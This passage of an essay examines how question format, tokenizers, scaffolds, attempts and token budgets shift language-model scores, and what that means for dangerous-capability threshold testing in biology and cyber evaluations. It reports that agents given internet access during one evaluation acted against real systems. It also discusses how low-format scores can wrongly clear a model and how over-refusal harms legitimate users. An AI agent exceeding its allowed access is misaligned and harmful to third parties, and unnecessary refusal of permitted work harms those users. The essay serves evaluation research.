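Here A's whole gain comes from the questions that changed, as expected if the commas were the cause. If A had gained 30 points on both kinds of question, its total scores would have been the same, but the commas could not have been the only reason. The tester might have allowed more written reasoning in one of the two runs. Testers can make this check without further testing by scoring the two kinds of question separately.

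The location of the mistakes is further evidence. A model that is bad at addition should make mistakes throughout the answer, while one that receives badly grouped digits should make them at the boundary between tokens, as GPT-3.5 did at the fourth digit. The tester should write down the expected mistakes before looking at the answers, since almost any set of mistakes will fit some theory afterwards. Even a correct prediction only identifies the cause of the mistakes and doesn't show that the model can add. A model trained with an awkward tokenizer may make exactly the expected mistakes because it never learned to add such numbers.

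### Who gains from the new format

Schools face the same problem when they test pupils who have disabilities or are still learning English. They may give these pupils extra time, read the questions aloud or provide a dictionary. These accommodations are meant to remove obstacles unrelated to the subject of the test, but they could also give some pupils an unfair advantage.

Researchers have often judged test accommodations by what the National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) calls the interaction hypothesis, which holds that a good accommodation should raise the scores of the pupils who need it and leave other pupils' scores alone. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a review by Sireci, Li and Scarpati that the Council commissioned, found that other pupils usually gained too, particularly from extra time. It proposed a weaker rule, known as differential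 boost, that the pupils who need the accommodation should gain more than the rest. Of the 14 experiments with disabled pupils that the Council lists, six found an interaction, two found a partial one and six found none.

The same test works for models. If A's tokenizer makes numbers without commas hard to add and B's does not, A should gain more from commas than B does, as in the example. But a differential boost can have other causes.

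The other group may do worse when the format changes. In one study, simplifying the English on a test narrowed the gap between pupils learning English and native speakers, and the researchers called it the most effective accommodation they had tried. According to the Council, the gap narrowed because the native speakers did worse on the simplified test. In the example, A could have stayed at 60% while B fell from 72% to 45%, and the interaction would still have been 27 points.

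The other group may also have no room to improve. This is common with language models, because many benchmarks have become too easy for the best of them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores were close together.

Weak models may also gain more from any easier format, whatever their tokenizer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared a harder and an easier way of testing the same ability in 13 open models with one to 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and trick questions, the harder method was to have the model write an answer, and the easier one was to have it choose between given answers. For grammar and predicting the next word, the harder method was to ask the model a question, and the easier one was to read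 its probabilities directly. The easier method generally helped smaller models more, and this difference was statistically significant on every task except the trick questions. In tests of one model at several points in its training, the easier method also revealed its abilities earlier.

They conclude that the extra demands of a test hide the abilities of weaker models. For the tasks with given answers, guessing could produce the same pattern. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers, it will get that share right when it has to write them. With two options it will also guess half of the rest, which multiplies its odds of being right by:

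(1 + *k*) ÷ *k*

The odds of a correct answer rise 11-fold for a model that knows 10% of the answers, but only 2.25-fold for one that knows 80%. The weaker model therefore appears to have more hidden ability, even though neither has any. The grammar and word-prediction results are better evidence because guessing is no more useful with one method than with the other.

A tester should compare model A with a model that is about equally good at arithmetic but has a different tokenizer, because if A gains more than a much stronger model does, this may only mean that A is weaker.

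### When the new format does part of the work

The National Research Council gives an invented example of an accommodation that passes the differential boost test but is still absurd. Pupils take a spelling test, and a week later take another in which they may ask for a dictionary. The pupils learning English improve, while the native speakers do not, perhaps because they could already spell most of the words or were reluctant to ask. The dictionary has helped only the pupils it was meant to help, but the second test no longer measures spelling.

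A tester has to list the steps of the task and check whether the new format does any that the test is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank distinguish an easier test from a purer one. Using smaller numbers makes an arithmetic test easier, while replacing a word problem with a bare sum makes it purer by removing a demand that is separate from arithmetic, even if the calculation stays equally hard. Commas group the digits but leave the addition to the model, so they are fair in a test of addition. They would spoil a test of whether a model can handle numbers as people actually type them.

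Romanou and colleagues checked that their altered questions still had the same answer and contained everything needed to find it. A language model judged samples of every kind of alteration, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typing errors and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, no crucial information was missing. This check works well for alterations that make a question harder to read, but it would not catch a new format that gives too much away, like the plus and multiplication signs that researchers added to the puzzles about unknown number words. A tester can check for this by deleting the part of the question that the answer depends on. If a model still does better than guessing, the format is giving away answers.

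The Council's own remedy is to compare scores with evidence from outside the test. A study from the 1980s did this for the SAT, the American college admission test. Some students with disabilities had up to 12 hours instead of about three. Students with learning disabilities who had extra time later got lower college grades than their scores predicted, and the gap was larger for those who had used more time. Their high school grades predicted their college grades well, so the extra time had apparently done more than compensate for the disability.

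For a language model, the outside evidence could be another test of the same skill or the model's success at real work. If A's 90% with commas predicts how well it keeps a company's accounts and its 60% does not, the 90% is the better measure. But the Council warns that outside measures can be poor too, so if teachers' ratings barely agree with a test, either the ratings or the test could be at fault. When Weston (2002) had a mathematics test read aloud to pupils, the new scores agreed only slightly better with their teachers' ratings.

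### What counts as an ability

These tests can show that A adds much better when numbers have commas, but not whether A counts as good at addition if everyone who uses it leaves the commas out. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what an ability is.

Firestone, Hu and Frank, and Millière and Rathkopf all separate ability from performance, and on their view A can add. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists tokenization and prompt format among the things that affect performance. Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair", so that neither fails because of an obstacle the other does not face. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.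 When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

If researchers excuse a model's mistakes, they should treat people's mistakes the same way. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the opposite habit of ignoring human slips but expecting a network to be nearly perfect before crediting it with an ability.

The other view is that the tokenizer is part of the system, so a failure in the format people use is a real failure. Nobody can use a language model without some tokenizer, and a trained model usually works badly with a different one. Baeumel and colleagues provide an argument for this view, although they do not go that far. If models with different tokenizers learn different tasks, an apparent obstacle to the ability may be part of what the model learned.

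*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) suggests defining a model's ability as the information in the probabilities it gives to pieces of text, and its performance as what it does when prompted. This distinction works well for grammar, but it does not separate a model from its tokenizer, because the model assigns those probabilities to tokens.

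Millière and Rathkopf's own criterion has a similar difficulty. They count an obstacle as separate from the ability if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. But a tokenizer plays a role in every answer, right or wrong, so the criterion, taken literally, would count most failures caused by tokenization as a lack of ability, which is the other side's conclusion.

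The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define ability more precisely, saying that a model is able to do something if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They treat the tokenizer and the prompt as conditions, not as parts of the model, though they admit that this is largely a convention. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

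To test whether a model's answer is an attempt at addition, a tester can change the question in two ways. If it is, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the plus sign becomes the word "plus". The tester discards answers that fail either check and grades the rest.

This procedure can be too generous, because a model that adds badly may look like one that is not trying. Suppose a model gets 70% of sums right in each wording, and its mistakes are random. It will get both wordings right 49% of the time, and when it makes a mistake, its two answers will rarely match. If the tester keeps only the sums with matching answers, nearly all of them will be correct, and the model will look almost perfect at addition. Harding and Sharadin say that testers should be careful when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but this model would appear to try on about half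 the sums, which is not a narrow range.

Under their definition, one good format is enough to show that a model can add. Failure in any number of formats doesn't prove that it can't, because another format might work. To compare models fairly, they recommend finding the best conditions for each one separately, which would make A the better adder, by 90% to 75%. But choosing the format with the highest score can inflate the result. A model whose true score is 70% in each of 20 formats will reach about 79% in its best one by chance, if the test has 100 questions and the results are independent. Testers can avoid this by choosing the format with one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

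Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from the ability to do something in a particular setting, which resolves much of the dispute. Model A has the general ability to add long numbers but does it poorly in software that leaves out the commas. A company choosing a model for that software should choose model B if it still leads when tested on more questions. Someone who wants to know what A could do for a user who is free to rewrite the question should look at the 90% score. Calling either score the model's "real" ability makes an unstated assumption about how people will use the model.

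The two views also agree, for example, that a model lacks the ability to add long numbers if its tokenizer kept it from learning how and no format, examples or instructions help. A little extra training is a useful test for a missing ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a model that learns a skill from very little training probably had it already.

### What researchers report

Readers of published results often cannot apply any of these tests because the papers leave out the necessary details. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning from four major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They searched each paper for mentions of tokens and checked by hand whether it described how the models split numbers.

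| What the paper did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentioned how the models split numbers | 11 |
| Compared models that split numbers differently, without saying so | 83 |
| Tested only models that split numbers the same way, without explaining why | 20 |
| Used models whose tokenizers are unknown, so that nobody can tell | 6 |

The conclusions of the 83 papers may still be correct. Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much the tokenizers mattered, and the effect is probably smaller when models write out their reasoning. They recommend that papers report the tokenizer along with a model's size and training data, and compare models with similar tokenizers where possible. Readers would then know when to suspect the tokenizer, but they couldn't isolate its effect, because finished models also differ in their training. Running the same questions in a second format would be more informative,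 and for most of these papers it would have taken little extra work.

Romanou and colleagues write that people who create benchmarks often do not check whether arbitrary effects of format undermine what the benchmark is supposed to measure. They cite a review of benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues (2025), which also found few statistical tests. The National Research Council similarly complained in 2004 that most studies of test accommodations had measured how much an accommodation changed pupils' scores, but few had examined whether the new scores were a better guide to what the pupils knew.

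## Testing for dangerous-capability thresholds

In tests for dangerous abilities, high scores are a warning, and developers clear a model by concluding from its low scores that it is below the threshold. A developer who ignores question format in these tests may release a model without the safeguards it needs. This is more serious than the harm from ignoring format in a research paper, which can mislead other researchers about a model's arithmetic.

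### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat.

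Nobody can test that directly by letting novices build weapons. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests of related skills and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score that suggests the model may have reached the real threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the real threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. High scores lead to more scrutiny, but if the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model without further tests. A format that lowers scores is therefore more dangerous than one that raises them.

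Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google examines it more closely, and may move the threshold if it thinks the model is still far from the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels gives some protection against a question format that lowers the model's score, as long as it lowers the score by no more than the gap.

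Anthropic no longer ties its decisions to fixed levels in this way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 version still describes thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed them. It argues each case in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

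A developer can act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did with its Astra model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it stepped up its testing of safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". The rules may also change, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework.

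### What the rules require of testers

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation among the elements that developers' policies share. The policies differ in how much detail they give.

OpenAI's rule, the most detailed of the three, is that tests should approximate what the relevant attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, so that anyone can retrain it, the testers should retrain it too. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats each round's result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

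Strictly speaking, a lower bound on capability can never show that a model is below a threshold. If a model can score at least 48%, it may also be able to score 60%. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements, states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has. Both can be true if the test is easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot recognize the right laboratory step in a list is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the whole procedure. But this reasoning fails if the format kept the model from showing what it knew. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

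Google says it tries to use appropriate scaffolds and computing power so that it tests the systems people are likely to build with a model. Because others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, it concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. In that area, it may also rely on how much its models are speeding up its own work.

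Anthropic's policy has moved from specific testing rules to general ones. According to its change log, an early version included details such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can quickly become outdated. The version of July 2026 contains no specific elicitation rule. In it, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. It covers its legal obligations in a separate document. Flexibility makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but it gives outsiders no stated standard for judging whether a low score came from a thorough test.

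The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more demanding. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least match what relevant misusers could achieve, and test the model with the kind of scaffold and tools people are expected to use. METR has published a framework text, written in the code's terms, that also requires such elicitation to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

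*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends both proper elicitation and consistent testing across models. These aims can conflict, because the same format can suit one model better than another. A common format helps track progress from one model to the next, but when the results will inform a decision about safeguards, testers also need to find a format that suits the model being tested.

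### Biology questions with and without options

Many tests of biological knowledge are multiple-choice, which makes them easy to grade. In one of them, ProtocolQA, the test-taker chooses how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. According to the system card for OpenAI's o1 model (2024), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI removed the options from 108 of these questions and had models write short answers, a version it considered harder and more realistic.

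OpenAI also had 19 scientists with doctorates take the new version. This step matters because a threshold only makes sense for the question format it was set in. Suppose experts average 80% with answer options and 55% without them, and a developer has set the threshold at 70%. If the developer removes the options but keeps the threshold, models as good as the experts will score about 55% and be judged below the dangerous level.

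Options can also give answers away. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models could answer about a third of its biology questions from the options alone, without seeing the question. One shortcut is to pick the longest option. If a model with no knowledge of biology used every such shortcut and guessed among four options on the rest, its expected score would be:

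1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50%

The usual correction for guessing would convert this score into an estimate that the model knows a third of the answers. O'Brien's group therefore also tested models on a subset of questions without the shortcuts, and on a version that never shows the model the options side by side.

Shortcuts raise scores, so they cause false alarms rather than missed dangers. A model that stays near 25% despite them probably lacks the knowledge, provided it could read the questions and the scoring program could read its answers. Multiple-choice questions are therefore more useful for clearing a model than for showing it is dangerous.

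Questions about DNA may instead understate a model's ability. *LAB-Bench* (2024), the larger collection of biology questions by Laurent and colleagues that includes ProtocolQA, also has questions about DNA sequences, which are long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. A textbook exercise is to work out what percentage of the letters are G or C. Tokens may hide these letters from a model, as they do the letters in words, so it could understand the exercise and still get it wrong.

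It is unclear how much this matters for current models. In the experiments on counting letters, most of the newer models did better with random strings than with English words, and DNA looks more like a random string. But DNA sequences are usually far longer. A tester could put a space between the letters and see whether the score rises. For a decision about safeguards, letting the model write a program to count the letters would be more useful, since anyone with a computer could run the program.

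### Scaffolds, attempts and token budgets

In tests of coding and hacking, a model usually works as an agent that gives commands, reads the results and tries again. The scaffold determines which tools it has and what their output looks like. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix 300 problems in real software. It solved 11% of them through an ordinary command line and 18% through an interface designed for language models. Part of the gain came from an editor that rejected changes containing obvious syntax errors; without that check, the model solved 15%. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and newer models may need less help, but the experiment shows that the interface alone can change a score by several points.

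Scores from different research groups can be much further apart. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a score of 29% in early 2024 on a set of hacking exercises for high school students. Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using simple prompts, ordinary tools and several attempts at each exercise. The groups used different models, so the difference is not due to the scaffold alone.

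Measured capability also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 small cyber challenges (91%) at least once. Its success rate on a single attempt could be much lower. The share solved at least once is more relevant if an attacker can retry in private, while the single-attempt rate is more relevant if one failure would alert the victim. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that safety evaluations fix the number of attempts in advance and report it.

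Agents also use tokens as they work, so when a test stops them early, the score reflects the token limit as well as the model's ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and several models could use up to 100 million tokens on it. The institute's paper on its ranges found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no technical skill, improved results by up to 59%.

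Forecasts also depend on the token budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can do with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the largest budget on "The Last Ones", so it may have understated what an attacker willing to use more tokens could already do.

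Even when every run is set up the same way, a tester has to decide what to count. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack "The Last Ones". It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so it scores 30% if only finished attacks count and 69% if every step does. If the danger threshold were 60%, the model would cross it only when steps are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which gives it 50% for steps and 0% for finished attacks. Finished attacks are a closer measure of the harm a model could do by itself. But counting steps gives earlier warning, and a person with some skill might be able to continue from where the model got stuck.

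### The Zero Energy range

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from its hardest cyber range so far. The range is a simulated network with stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

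GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, a figure that Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) also reports. All 12 succeeded, which shows that the model can do this task under these conditions, though its true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the quickest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in computing costs.

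The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but means the results do not apply to the public version. No security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more initial access than intended. This may have done part of the task for them, and only runs without the mistake can show how much it helped.

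The institute reasonably treats the result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, but the range could not establish the rating by itself. The threshold refers to many well-protected real-world systems, or to new attack strategies against such targets, and the range was one simulated network that nobody was defending.

The same models look quite different on other tests. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of the first three levels. These tasks differ from the institute's in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't measure a format effect. It does show that a score of zero can miss skills a model has, since a tester who had only the Zero Energy result would have seen no sign of those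 Sol used to solve one in six of Irregular's hard challenges.

Making a test more realistic can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. These precautions are necessary, but a model that needs the internet for an attack may now do worse in the test than it would for an attacker.

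### What a high or a low score shows

If a model repeatedly carries out a dangerous task under realistic conditions, it can do that task, even if it scores poorly on other tests. GPT-6 Astra's success on the cyber range still counts even though it failed the Elite challenges. Failure in one format is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model may have had too few tokens, no suitable tool or a question it couldn't read. High scores need careful interpretation when the format is unrealistic, as with multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods.

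This asymmetry matters more for dangerous abilities than for ordinary ones because an attacker can choose the format. A company that buys a model for its accounts has to use it with the company's own software, but an attacker can rewrite the question, add a calculator, try a different scaffold and keep whatever works. Whether a tokenizer is part of a model's ability hardly matters here, since the danger comes from what a person can do with the whole system. To rule out that danger, a tester needs the model's score in the best format an attacker could realistically use.

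Realistic test conditions depend on who might misuse the model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who could download an elaborate scaffold but would not build one. They cannot retrain a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, but anyone with the right hardware can retrain one whose weights are public. If the worry is instead that a model will cause harm by itself inside a company, the relevant tools and budget are the ones it has there.

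### Three formats and a pass mark

Suppose a developer asks models to answer, in their own words, 100 questions about fixing failed experiments. A model that scores 60% or higher needs extra safeguards. The developer tries three formats, none of which gives away the answers, and randomly splits the questions in half.

| Format | First half | Second half | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, immediate answer | 46% | 50% | 48% |
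| Written reasoning | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| Written reasoning and a search tool | 68% | 64% | 66% |

The model scores below the threshold in the default format and on average across the three formats (56%), but not in the best format. The best format's result matters most because anyone can ask for written reasoning and use a search engine. The average reflects what a misuser would get by picking a format at random and never learning which works best.

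But the 66% could be partly luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is about five points for 100 questions:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

If the three formats were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average, or roughly four points. The inflation is smaller if all three formats use the same questions, because an easy set then raises all the scores together. It is also smaller if one format really is better. One format does seem likely to be better here, since equally good formats would produce a gap of 18 points or more between the best and the worst only about 3% of the time. Even after subtracting the full four points, the model scores 62%.

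The developer can avoid the inflation by choosing the format on one half of the questions and scoring the model on the other. The search tool gives the best result on the first half, and the model scores 64% with it on the second. The developer can then swap the halves so that every question is used for scoring. The search tool again gives the best result, and the model scores 68% on the first half. The average is 66%, the same as before, but the developer no longer has to worry that choosing the best-scoring format inflated it.

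This still does not prove that the model's true score is above 60%, because the margin of error is about nine points either way. Whether that matters depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must be 95% confident that a model's true score is below 60% before clearing it, the highest passing score on 100 questions is 51%. Under that rule, the model's 55% with written reasoning would not have cleared it either. With 400 questions, a model could score almost 56% and still be cleared.

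### Cost, endless formats and false alarms

Testing in three formats costs about three times as much as testing in one. The extra cost hardly matters for short questions that a program can grade, but it does for free answers that experts have to read and for agents that run for hours. On "The Last Ones", the institute ran three of the older models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each with up to 100 million. Allowing more tokens per run meant doing fewer runs, which made the average less certain.

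Testers can save money by stopping early. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which keeps an evaluation running where the results are still uncertain and ends it where they are precise enough. Testers also don't need to try extra formats once a model has clearly passed the threshold in a realistic one. Skipping extra formats because a score is very low is riskier, since the format may be causing the low score, as GPT-3.5's trouble with long sums without commas and Phi-4's unreadable answers show. Testers can catch such cases with little effort by reading a sample of the wrong answers.

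The second objection is that no tester can show that a model is safe, because there is always another format to try. This is true, and it is why OpenAI speaks of a lower bound. But testers can make a decision without certainty. They can concentrate on formats that the relevant misusers could use, and stop when neither several quite different formats nor a little extra training raises the score further. Their conclusion should also expire, because a better scaffold can make a model more dangerous after its release without any change to the model itself. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

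The most serious objection to using a model's best score across formats is that it causes more false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model's true score is 55% in every format. On a 100-question test in one format, the model has an 18% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If the developer takes the best of three formats, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 45%. Unnecessary safeguards do harm, for example when a model refuses to help biologists with legitimate work. A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level would have larger consequences, because the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

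Asking more questions reduces false alarms without hiding real capabilities. With 400 questions, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 7%, even when developers use the best score from three formats. Developers can also treat the first result as a screening test, as OpenAI and Google do, and investigate further before deciding. This works best if the screening test errs on the side of caution, because further investigation can correct a false alarm but may never happen if the test wrongly clears a model.

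A developer also has a commercial interest in the result. If it can choose the format after seeing the scores, it can report the 48% and truthfully say that the score came from the default format. Writing down the formats, token budget, number of attempts and pass mark before testing would make that harder. Publishing all the scores would let outsiders see how much the decision depended on the format.
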